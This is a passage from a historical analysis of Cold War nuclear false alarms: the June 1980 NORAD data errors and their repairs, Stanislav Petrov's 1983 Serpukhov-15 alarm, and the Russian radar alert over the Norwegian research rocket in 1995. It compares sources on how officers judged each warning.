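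Disagreement between the posts was useful mainly for locating the fault. In a real attack, NORAD's computers should have sent the same warning data to every post. If SAC's screen showed 200 missiles while NORAD and the Pentagon showed none, the fault was probably between NORAD's computers and SAC's screen. Carter had asked whether the two computer systems were connected. Brzezinski answered in *Missile Warning Incident* that they were, but that they had apparently not behaved alike despite the connection.

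This third reason depended largely on luck, because the chip happened to put different errors in different messages. If it had put the same twos into every outgoing message, SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie would all have seen the same nonexistent attack, just as the command posts had in November. The lack of sensor detections would still have exposed the error, and so would an impossible sequence.

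### A real attack behind the false data

Hart and Goldwater thought the officers had done well to recognise the error, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They asked what would happen if a real attack followed stray data, since staff looking for the source of the error might neglect the system's main job. The senators wrote of erroneous data "introduced into the system", which covers a deliberate act by an enemy as well as an accident.

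Two of the three reasons for disbelief would be dangerous in that situation. Real missiles mixed with random counts would form no logical sequence, and the command posts would still disagree with one another. An officer who had learned from 3 June to treat both as signs of a fault would have grounds to dismiss a real attack. Someone watching the direct sensor feeds could still tell the real missiles from the false ones. Brown had a related worry and told Carter on 7 June that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored".

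The best argument for SAC's slow stand-down on 6 June is that false counts were still reaching its display after the conference had closed. While they continued, a new, genuine warning might have been hard to pick out. Keeping the crews in their aircraft for a few more minutes, with the engines off, was a small precaution.

The senators linked the problem to checklists. In a real attack, officers under great pressure would need procedures prepared in advance, but the senators doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario. They asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement. On 3 June the balance seems to have been wrong, because the officers judged the data correctly but the procedures still continued, up to a threat assessment conference and the launch of an aircraft.

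### The repairs

After 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed software to recognise the error and interrupt the false messages, but this first automatic check did not stop the messages of 6 June. NORAD then switched to its backup computer, which used completely different hardware and software and did not need the multiplexer. The switch left NORAD without some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open at all times, so that one could immediately tell another that a display was wrong.

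Engineers never fully proved that they had found the faulty part. Ford Aerospace, a contractor, concluded that the 74175 chip had caused the June events, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. He also warned that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. Replacing one chip was therefore not enough, and the more important repairs dealt with what any faulty part could do to a message.

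For the simplest fix, NORAD replaced the blank attack report used to check the lines with a standard communications test message that had no field for a number of missiles. An error in the new message could still make a line look faulty, but could no longer be mistaken for an attack.

NORAD also added error-detecting codes, including a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number under a special rule for binary arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. If the remainders differ, the message changed on the way. For example, with 1011 as the divisor, the message 0000 has a remainder of 000, while 0010, which is binary for two, has a remainder of 110. If a faulty chip turns the first message into the second after the sender has attached 000, the receiver calculates 110 and rejects the message.

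The code has to be attached before the message reaches the faulty part, because a code calculated afterwards would match the wrong digits. Hart and Goldwater describe the new check as "end-to-end", and NORAD added programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. These checks test only whether a message has arrived unchanged, so they would have passed the false attack of November 1979, when the false data were already in NORAD's computers before the message went out. At first people, and only later software, checked whether the attack itself made sense.

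Some of the changes involved people earlier. A new display in Cheyenne Mountain showed what NORAD was sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded whenever an active missile warning went out. By May 1981, according to GAO, NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning message. An officer at NORAD could now see a false report as it went out, instead of first learning of trouble from a SAC telephone call, as happened in June 1980.

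The last important repair replaced SAC's standing instruction to alert the crews on any sign of attack. Budura records that under the new rule, SAC would wait for a medium or high confidence rating from NORAD, or for direct data from the sensors. The rating was the NORAD commander's judgement of whether a warning was real, and it had a good record. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that the commander's rating was "no" each time.

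The Pentagon sent the commands a message about the new procedures on 12 June and held a conference call the next day to make sure that everyone understood them, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report dated 14 June. What the commands were told is still withheld in the version declassified in January 2025.

If this rule had been in force on 3 June, SAC's controller would have seen 200 SLBMs on the screen but nothing from the satellites or Pave Paws, and would have had no reason to send anybody to the aircraft. In a real attack the rule should cause little delay, since the satellites would normally give SAC direct data soon after a launch. The delay would be more serious if the satellite link had failed and submarines had fired from close to the coast, because the crews would have to wait for the radars or for NORAD's commander, with only a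 few minutes to get the bombers off the ground.

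## An attack too small to believe: Serpukhov-15 in September 1983

In both American alarms, officers could check the false display against sensors that had detected nothing. The Soviet alarm of September 1983 began in the sensor. A satellite picked up bright infrared light from the direction of an American missile field, and a computer classified the light as a rocket launch. The screens at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Oko satellites, showed one missile and then five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command that night, judged the alarm false. Kimball and Forden both quote his best-known explanation: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

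The American officers of 1979 and 1980 did not give size as a main reason for disbelieving the warnings, so the popular idea that officers dismiss small attacks rests largely on this one night. The evidence about that night is thin because documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). That leaves memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Petrov kept silent for about ten years. The alarm became public only when his former commander, Colonel General Yury Votintsev, disclosed it after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to an Associated Press interview in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015). Petrov then gave interviews over many years. His accounts are consistent on the main events but differ on when he telephoned his superiors and which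 reason mattered most.

### How clouds came to look like rockets

An Oko satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across. Podvig reported in 2002 that the satellite's sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the earth's surface, so the satellites watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle.

Forden and colleagues believe the sensors worked at infrared wavelengths near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust shine brightly. As with the American satellites, cold air absorbs the same wavelengths and dims reflected sunlight. The grazing view strengthens this effect because the light crosses more of the lower atmosphere. At 4.3 micrometres, the absorption also hides a missile until it has climbed 30 to 40 kilometres.

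High clouds can defeat this arrangement because they float above much of the absorbing air. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit and watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field. Malmstrom lay on a line between the satellite and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the angles let them act as mirrors and send many times more light towards the satellite. As different clouds reflected the sun, the number of apparent launches rose from one to five.

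Forden and colleagues present this as a guess, and the timing doesn't quite fit. When it was just after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, so the sun there should have been well above the horizon, too high to lie along a line that grazes the ground. The general cause is better established than the exact geometry. A high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting conditions, and Podvig's 2002 history also attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun.

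### The night in order

Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, a history of the end of the arms race, gives the fullest account of the night, based partly on an interview with Petrov. Petrov was more of an engineer than a soldier. He was deputy chief of the department for combat algorithms and spent most days in a nearby building, fixing the warning system's software. Twice a month he took a shift as commander to stay familiar with how the system behaved.

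Petrov's twelve-hour shift began in the evening. Hoffman dates the shift to 26 September, which would put the alarm on the 27th, but other accounts place the alarm just after midnight on the 26th. The satellite on watch was sending the computer more than thirty objects to examine, instead of the usual fifteen to twenty. The computer compared each one with the known characteristics of a rocket flare and discarded those that did not match. Petrov attributed the extra objects to this satellite's unusually high sensitivity. They may have been an early sign of the reflections that caused the alarm.

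At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word LAUNCH in red. A light on the wall map marked one American missile base, and the display gave the detection a rating of "high reliability". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov remembered the rating as "highest". Hoffman writes that nothing like this had happened before.

Petrov ordered the crew back to their seats to check the satellite and the computer. A full check took ten minutes. The satellite also carried an optical telescope as a backup, but its pictures were so dim that specialists had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before they could use them. The specialists saw no missile, and Petrov saw none on his own monitor. Before the checks had finished, he telephoned the command post above his own and reported a false alarm. The duty officer accepted this without asking why.

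Two minutes later, while Petrov was still holding the telephone, the panel showed a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The red letters changed to MISSILE ATTACK, and the system automatically sent a signal to higher levels of the military. Petrov told the duty officer again that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Petrov told the BBC that he realised only 23 minutes later that nothing had happened.

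In the BBC's version, Petrov made one call, after all five launches had appeared. The difference matters to the question of size because, in Hoffman's version, Petrov had already dismissed the warning of a one-missile attack before he saw five.

### A size rule already in the software

Hoffman and the BBC agree that the message changed as the count rose, although the BBC translates the later wording as "missile strike". Podvig also writes that several launches corresponded to a "missile attack" warning. The software at Serpukhov-15 therefore already contained a rule about attack size. It issued one message for a single detected launch and a more serious one at some threshold between two and five launches. None of these accounts gives the exact number.

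The rule affected alerts to higher command as well as the words on the panel. In Hoffman's account, the automatic signal to higher command went out with the MISSILE ATTACK warning. Podvig describes Soviet warning levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". He thinks some alarms may have gone directly up the chain of command, followed by the duty officers' evaluation.

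Neither this rule nor Petrov's training treated one missile as an attack, but they differed at five. The software raised the alarm level when more launches appeared, whereas Petrov had learned to expect a massive strike and still considered five missiles far too few. Several hundred missiles would have met both standards.

A rising count is good evidence only if the detections are independent. Five rockets would each have produced their own heat. If sun glint caused the alarm, one satellite was looking in one direction at several clouds under the same sun. Once one cloud had passed the computer's tests, others like it were likely to pass too, so the later detections added much less evidence than the change of message implied.

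The reliability rating had a similar weakness, because it seems to have measured how well a signal matched a rocket flare, and a very bright reflection could match well. Petrov recalled that a detected target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that anything could have passed them all under the circumstances. The strength of the alert made him more suspicious, although the rating was meant to give the duty officer confidence. He knew the software well enough to find a perfect result odd, but an officer without that background might have found it convincing.

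### Petrov's reasons, from one interview to the next

Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had a "funny feeling in my gut", and Sweeney (2022) repeats the phrase in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov gave different reasons in later interviews.

| Interview | Reasons that appear in it | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 1999, as quoted by Sweeney | Five missiles were too few | A feeling in the gut |
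| Hoffman, 2006 | A war would begin with a massive strike; the system had known faults; the telescope showed nothing | Not sure; a gut instinct |
| BBC, 2013 | Other operators had registered no missiles; the alert was suspiciously strong | 50-50 |
| Associated Press, 2015, in The Times of Israel | Ground radar could not confirm a launch | 50-50 |

The attack's small size is prominent in the 1999 and 2006 interviews but absent from the 2013 and 2015 articles. Journalists chose what to print, so the omission doesn't show that Petrov had changed his mind, but it does make it harder to say that he based his decision on the number of missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* calls the small number his "main reason". Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* is more cautious and says that Petrov recalled his decision as partly an educated guess.

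Petrov's instructors had told him many times in training that an American nuclear attack would be massive. When the panel showed a single launch, he told himself that this was not the way to start a nuclear war. The missile was therefore probably not part of a planned war, but it could still have been launched by accident or by a rogue crew. Petrov considered both possibilities, but he knew about the locks and precautions on missiles and thought that even two officers conspiring together could not launch one.

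When the other four launches appeared, Hoffman describes Petrov thinking mainly about the instruments: earlier glitches, the satellites' positions, the empty telescope images and the radars, which had detected nothing. This sequence indicates that the apparent attack's small size shaped Petrov's first reaction, and that he then looked for other grounds before repeating his judgement. It doesn't show whether anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

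He had good reason to distrust the system. The Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982, before it was ready, and had told Petrov's team that the faults could wait. Of the first thirteen satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. Satellites also carried a device that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground. According to Podvig, it had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites by 1983, when the designers removed it. This record made a false alarm more likely, but it would have given Petrov just as much reason to doubt a warning of a real attack.

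The telescope gave Petrov better evidence. It was on the same satellite as the main sensor, so it was not a fully separate source, but people looked at its images directly, bypassing the software that had raised the alarm. The BBC calls the people who reported no missiles "satellite radar operators", but they were probably the specialists in the dark room. Petrov said they were only a support service and the rules required him to rely on the computer's readings. If so, he departed from procedure when he gave their report so much weight.

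The ground radars could not have helped Petrov when he made his calls, within a few minutes of the alarm. An American ICBM needed about 35 minutes to reach the Soviet Union, and the radars might not detect it until the last 7 to 15 minutes, so a real missile would have gone undetected by radar for at least 20 minutes after launch. Hoffman acknowledges that it was probably too early for the radars to detect anything. The lack of radar detections became good evidence of a false alarm only later, which fits Petrov's recollection that he waited 23 minutes for relief.

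Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March, and on 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov still considered a surprise attack unlikely. He thought nuclear war too devastating for either side to choose, and he privately dismissed his own leaders' talk about the American enemy as bombast. An officer who took that talk seriously could have read the same five launches as the start of the attack the leadership feared.

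### Whether he withheld the alarm

Kimball and Forden report that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. The BBC article also first says he decided not to report the launches, but later says he called headquarters and reported a malfunction. Hoffman, the Associated Press and Podvig all say he reported the alarm as false. Hoffman and Podvig add that the system had already sent the alert up automatically. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

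Petrov almost certainly did not keep the alarm to himself. The officers above him received both the alarm and his opinion that it was false. Accounts may differ on this because Serpukhov-15 was responsible for validating warnings from the satellites. An officer who called an automatic alert false was refusing to validate it, and a journalist could shorten that to a refusal to pass it on.

It is harder to establish how much depended on his opinion. Hoffman writes that if the alarm had been validated, the General Staff would in theory have directed the retaliation. Missiles would have been made ready and silo hatches opened, with only minutes for a decision. The BBC goes further and calls a retaliatory strike "almost certain". Blair (2014), an analyst of nuclear command systems, held that the Soviet Union had followed the United States into an "accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning". If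 he was right, a validated alarm from Serpukhov-15 would have been extremely dangerous.

Podvig disagrees. He describes several stages between Petrov's desk and a missile launch:

- Two higher command posts stood between Serpukhov-15 and the General Staff, which had the authority to act on a warning.
- If the General Staff accepted the alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders.
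- The leaders could then issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the system physically could not carry out a launch order, and this command connected the channels that would transmit one.
- The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch.

Podvig thinks somebody would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov's report. The worst realistic outcome was a preliminary command, and he finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering one. He concludes that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, also played down Petrov's decision to the Associated Press. He thought the leadership would have waited for the radars before retaliating. That is a shorter wait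 than Podvig describes, but it would still have exposed the error.

Podvig had earlier given the satellites a larger role, calling them vital for a launch-on-warning capability in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994). In his later account, he accepts that the Soviet system could technically have supported such a launch but maintains that its planners did not rely on one. The two statements differ more in emphasis than in fact, because a country can have a capability without making its use the normal procedure.

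The best support for his later view comes from earlier Soviet false alarms. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm activated the procedure for retaliation.

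The comparison with January 1978 is imperfect, because from the early 1980s the Soviet Union was moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, and the autumn of 1983 was tenser. But by Podvig's account, even under the newer plan the launch order would not have come until the first explosions. His case is therefore stronger than the claim that one telephone call prevented a nuclear war, although nobody can know how the General Staff would have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

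The military still set up a commission to investigate the alarm, which reported to the minister of defence. Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted to blame human error to avoid admitting that the Soviet Union had rushed a flawed system into service.

### If the clouds had produced hundreds

Forden writes that the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake if the same sun glint had produced hundreds of apparent launches. In his explanation of the alarm, the number of missiles on the display depended on how many clouds reflected the sun at the right angle, not on American plans. Petrov reached the right answer by reasoning from the size of the attack because the error happened to be small.

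If the panel had shown hundreds of launches, that argument would have counted against a false alarm. His instructors had taught him to expect a massive strike, and the display would have shown one at the highest reliability. The empty telescope images would have become his best evidence of an error, and they would have been more convincing than they were that night, since observers could miss one faint plume much more easily than several hundred. He would still have distrusted the software, but acting on that distrust would have been far riskier.

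Hoffman's description gives some reason to doubt that the total could have reached the hundreds that night. The satellite was sending the computer a little over thirty objects, so if all of them had passed the tests at once, the panel would have shown about thirty launches. The total could have grown, because the computer replaced discarded objects with new ones. But even thirty would have been much harder for an officer to dismiss as absurd than five, because thirty missiles could carry out a deliberate strike on command posts.

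The effect of a larger false attack again depends on Soviet procedure. If Blair is right about launch on warning, it could have led to a real launch before the radars had time to contradict the warning. If Podvig is right, it would have made a preliminary command more likely, but no explosions would have followed. Even in Podvig's account, small numbers gave some protection, because Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and chosen not to retaliate.

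### A second angle

In March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched an Oko satellite called Cosmos-1546 into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Forden and colleagues think that Cosmos-1546, positioned over the eastern Atlantic, served as a backup for the satellites in long elliptical orbits. A cloud that reflects sunlight towards one satellite will not usually reflect it towards another in a very different place, so at least one should have had a view free of glare.

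They infer this purpose mainly from the timing and the viewing angle. Forden says only that the Soviet Union "apparently" launched the new fleet to provide a second view. The 1983 alarm cannot have been the only motive for widening the satellites' view, because in September 1979 the government had already ordered a new generation of satellites to detect missiles against the earth's surface and watch the oceans for submarine launches. The first of these was not launched until February 1991. Cosmos-1546 belonged to the older type, so the alarm may have prompted early use of existing satellites in a new position.

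Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections. Designing such a filter requires examples of the natural effects it should reject. The Soviet designers had an advantage because Oko sent nearly all its raw data to the ground, which let them build up a detailed record of how clouds and sunlight behaved.

A second satellite provides the quick check for reflections from high cloud that Petrov lacked. His crew could have compared the two views within minutes of the first siren, without knowing how many missiles the United States would fire. A second satellite does not replace the radars, because it detects infrared light like the first, and a fault in shared ground software could put the same false missiles in both sets of results.

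## One real rocket that fitted an attack plan: Norway in January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a real rocket, unlike the missiles on the displays in 1979, 1980 and 1983, which did not exist. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it at 06:24 GMT from Andøya, an island off the northwest coast of Norway, to study the Northern Lights. It was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage sounding rocket, which carries instruments to a great height and falls back without going into orbit. *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report by Higgins from the following week, gives its length as 21 metres, its weight as about six tons and its flight time as 23 minutes. It flew north towards the pole, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and came down in the Arctic sea.

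The rocket passed through the view of an early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula in Russia's far northwest. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the system generated an alarm. The Russian government has never released an account of what happened next. Much of the usual story was reconstructed from the rocket's known flight path, and the rest comes from interviews and press statements.

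### A research rocket that moved like a Trident

The Trident is an American submarine-launched missile. A distant radar misses the first part of its flight, because the curve of the earth blocks the radio waves until the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon. Forden and colleagues worked out what the Russian radar would have detected of the Black Brant:

- The first two stages fell away at low altitude and never rose above the horizon.
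- The third stage burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance at which a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile.
- The fourth stage, with its motor burning, had roughly the speed and altitude of a Trident flying on its second stage.
- The rocket ejected its nosecone at an altitude and speed similar to a Trident's.

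The radar could therefore detect only two of the four stages, and those two moved like the first and second stages of a Trident. In *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, Wright (2015) explains that the radar's resolution was too low to measure the size of the stages, so it had to rely on their position and speed. He writes that a computer compared these data with a stored database and identified the rocket as a Trident. Forden and colleagues, more cautiously, call it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at these signs, but nobody outside Russia has published the software.

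Russian officers' recollections support the general picture. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes General Anatoly Sokolov of the missile-warning forces, who said that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight. He also said that on the best trajectory this rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, the distance he gave to Moscow. That range is believable, because over flat ground a projectile can travel about twice as far as it can climb when fired straight up, and this one climbed 1,500 kilometres. Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, well within that range.

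The radar crew apparently didn't consider whether one missile made sense as an attack. Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system whom the museum also quotes, said the duty officers had no time to consult their superiors and followed their instructions, as they had in dozens of drills. They also feared becoming scapegoats, as others had after the German teenager Mathias Rust flew past Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square in 1987. By Devyanin's account, the officers in 1995 reported what the radar had detected, whereas Petrov had told his superiors that he judged the alarm to be false.

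### A plan that begins with one missile

Petrov's instructors had taught him to expect a massive attack. But planners also worried about a precursor strike, a small first blow meant to open the way for a large one. The Norwegian rocket fitted a version of this plan that would work as follows:

1. An American submarine in the Norwegian Sea fires one Trident, which climbs steeply and heads away from Russia.
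2. The Trident crosses the route that ICBMs would take from the main Minuteman fields to Moscow. NASA's tracking data show that the Black Brant crossed this route.
3. The Trident's warheads explode at high altitude. One missile can carry several, enough for a whole pattern of explosions. They disturb the upper atmosphere so badly that radar signals cannot pass through it properly.
4. The main attack follows. Russian radars can no longer tell how many ICBMs are coming, or how many Tridents from the North Atlantic, and the warheads destroy Russia's missiles on the ground.

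This plan starts with a single missile, so an officer could not dismiss the alarm just because nobody would begin a war with so few. The rocket's direction did not rule out an attack either, since the warheads would not need to come down on Russian soil.

It is less certain that Russian commanders thought of this plan on the day. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, includes a 2014 article from the Russian military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that described a high-altitude explosion as one way the Americans might begin a massive attack. A writer in another Russian newspaper recalled that the military was studying this possibility at the time. Both articles appeared long after the event, and neither quotes an order or a log. Chatham House, a London policy institute, mentions another possible fear, a strike on the Kola peninsula itself,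 where Russia bases nuclear submarines. An American submarine had collided with a Russian one in the Arctic in 1993.

Officers could test the precursor theory by looking for the hundreds of missiles that should have been on their way, because a blinding strike achieves little unless a large attack soon follows.

### What probably cleared the rocket

Russia had a full fleet of nine Oko satellites in early 1995, according to Forden and colleagues. Chatham House names two of them, Cosmos-2217 and Cosmos-2261, as covering the American missile fields during the launch. These satellites would have detected an ICBM launch well before the radars could. It was around midnight over the fields, so sunlit clouds could not have caused a false alarm like the one in 1983. Forden and colleagues think a precursor strike with no ICBMs behind it "would have puzzled even the coldest Cold Warrior".

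This evidence was incomplete for the first few minutes, because an attacker could fire the blinding missile first and the ICBMs a little later. But in this plan the explosions blind the radars, so the satellites should still have detected the later launches.

Submarine attacks were harder to detect because the satellites could not cover the oceans. Russia had only its radars to detect Tridents launched from the Atlantic, and a precursor strike would have disabled those radars. In the Pacific, neither radars nor satellites covered one corridor, and Forden and colleagues calculate that Tridents using it could have destroyed Moscow without warning. The single missile made little sense as preparation for an ICBM attack, since the satellites were working, but more sense as preparation for a submarine attack from the Atlantic, about which the Russians had much less information.

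This gap may explain why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its path, before ending the alert. That timing fits a 23-minute flight, which would peak after eleven or twelve minutes. Every minute without an explosion, or without more missiles rising over the Atlantic horizon, made an attack less likely.

The rocket's course also helped officers at the warning station, who told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that they had sorted the matter out quickly because the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, in the Norwegian Arctic. A Russian article from 2018, also in the Russia Matters collection, says the military told President Boris Yeltsin that the rocket wasn't approaching Russian territory, so it could not blind the radars. The claim about the radars is doubtful if Forden and colleagues are right about the geometry. The course ruled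 out a warhead aimed at Moscow or the Kola bases, but a blinding explosion over the Arctic remained possible for some minutes more.

### Clearing a missile by where it will land

A threat fan is wide while a missile's motor is burning, because the missile can still gain speed and change direction. Once the motor stops, gravity largely determines the path, and a computer can narrow the fan to a small area. In March 1980, this narrowing quickly showed that the Soviet missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands were not a threat, although the fan for one of them had reached North America.

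According to Odom's record, SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time on 14 March. Two minutes later, the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once the duty officers had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, a Soviet peninsula northeast of the Kurils. Alaska lies farther on in roughly the same direction, which probably explains why the early fan reached so far. Odom thought the officers might have managed without the conference but were prudent to call it.

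Odom mentions two missile tracks, but Hart and Goldwater count four missiles, all SS-N-6s. Neither account explains the difference, though perhaps only two of the four missiles drew the conference's attention. The senators also date the launches to 15 March, perhaps because it was already the 15th by Greenwich time.

As in 1995, the missiles were real and nobody was reassured by how few there were. The American officers feared that a warhead would land in North America, and they could dismiss that fear once the predicted landing point was in Kamchatka. Predicting where the Norwegian rocket would land could not fully rule out an attack, because a warhead meant to blind radars would explode long before it landed. The Russians therefore had to watch the rocket for longer and look elsewhere for the main attack.

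Radar tracking can also produce a convincing error. In the Oregon false alarm of October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar reported an SLBM "with high confidence", but no second radar confirmed it. Hart and Goldwater blamed the old rocket body, although Odom (1979) had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, two days after the alarm, that further investigation made such an object look like a less probable cause.

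### The notice that did not reach the radar crews

Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994, its Foreign Ministry sent the foreign embassies in Oslo a letter naming a four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where each stage would fall, and a launch window of 5 a.m. to noon between 15 January and 10 February. Higgins writes that Norway also posted a notice for pilots on an international network and radioed the details to ships on the day of the launch. A Russian scientist was among the visitors at the range.

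Accounts differ on what became of the letter. Chatham House reports one claim that the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass it to the military and another, from US senator Pat Roberts, that it got lost in the mail. Podvig thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received it.

Even if the letter had been delivered, it might not have prevented the alarm. It listed the waters ships should avoid but didn't describe how high the rocket would climb or how it would look on radar. The scientists had to wait for suitable conditions, so the letter covered any morning in a period of nearly four weeks. Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, and an official could easily have assumed that this would be another small one. Podvig notes that this rocket was much larger than any launched there before.

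Still, an officer who knew about the letter would have had a good innocent explanation for a single rocket from Andøya, which would have been far more useful than a theory about how many missiles the United States would fire first. A 1988 agreement required the Soviet Union and the United States to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but it did not cover scientific rockets. After the alarm, Norway changed its notification procedures.

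Washington and Moscow later planned a joint centre for sharing warning data. Forden dismisses the idea. He reports that American defence officials admitted that in 1995 the centre could only have helped to pass on the launch notice. But the notice had not reached the radar crews, so help in passing it on would have been an improvement. His objection is stronger for a genuine crisis, when Russia would not trust the United States to report its own attack.

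### Yeltsin's briefcase

The news agency Interfax made the incident public that afternoon, hours after the rocket had landed. Citing a military source, it reported that Russian defences had shot down a rocket. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour after publishing it.

The next day, Yeltsin said he had used his "black suitcase", the nuclear briefcase, for the first time. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* quotes him as saying he had contacted the defence minister and his generals at once and "tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". He can hardly have tracked it from the beginning, because the alarm first had to pass through the command centres.

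Other parts of Yeltsin's account are also odd. He called the rocket "not so big" and suggested that somebody had been testing Russia's defences. Higgins points out that it was one of the largest rockets ever launched from Andøya and carried transmitters that made it almost impossible to miss. The Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya at the time, and the chief of the General Staff used the incident to answer talk of military decline, boasting that three tracking stations had followed the rocket. According to Russia Matters, the forces that ran the early-warning system had a further motive, because they were trying to stop the Strategic Missile Forces from taking over parts of it and a dramatic alert showed how useful they were.

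Podvig has found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirms that the briefcases were active on 25 January. Some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the following day. The main parts of the story therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Part of the story | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Norway gave notice and launched a research rocket | The letter and Norwegian statements | Documented |
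| Russian radar detected the rocket and the system raised an alarm | Russian officers and press statements | Well supported, but no log is public |
| The radar computers took the rocket for a Trident | A comparison of flight paths by Forden and colleagues | A strong inference |
| Commanders considered a precursor strike | Later articles and reconstructions | Plausible |
| Satellites reassured the commanders | The known coverage of the satellites | A strong inference |
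| Yeltsin used the briefcase during the flight | His own statement the next day | Doubtful |

### The most dangerous moment, or three out of ten

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in his book *War Scare* (1999) because, he argued, no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened such a briefcase in the belief that an attack might be under way. That argument fails if the briefcase scene took place the next day.

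Other Western accounts claim more than their evidence supports. The arms control writer Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that senior officers were believed to have told Yeltsin he had to launch. None of the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected reports such advice, though one says Yeltsin was offered the option of retaliating and did not hurry. Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack. But he also says Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming, which makes it hard to see why Russia would have launched.

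James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave Congress a milder description in 1996, of some sort of alert, short of a full strategic one, and "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepted that the alarm had reached Yeltsin's briefcase but wrote that it reportedly never reached the launch crews. Vladimir Dvorkin, who also played down the 1983 alarm, said there had been no danger, "none at all".

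Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at three out of ten. He considered it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, although it probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol had treated Yeltsin's direct involvement as known. He argues mainly, as he does about 1983, that Moscow would normally wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching anything. At most, the leadership could have issued the preliminary command, and there is no account of it doing so.

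If Podvig is right about the procedure, even a real blinding explosion over the Arctic would not have met the condition for retaliation. A precursor strike would also have helped the United States less, because Russia's decision to retaliate would not have depended on an accurate count of incoming missiles.

Podvig's view fits the evidence better than Pry's, but the Russian claim that the incident proved the system worked is too generous. The radar detected the rocket correctly, and the satellites probably worked properly. But the warning system seems to have mistaken a research rocket for a missile, and Russian officials had failed to get a month-old letter to the people who needed it. As Wright argues, low political tension also helped by making commanders sceptical.

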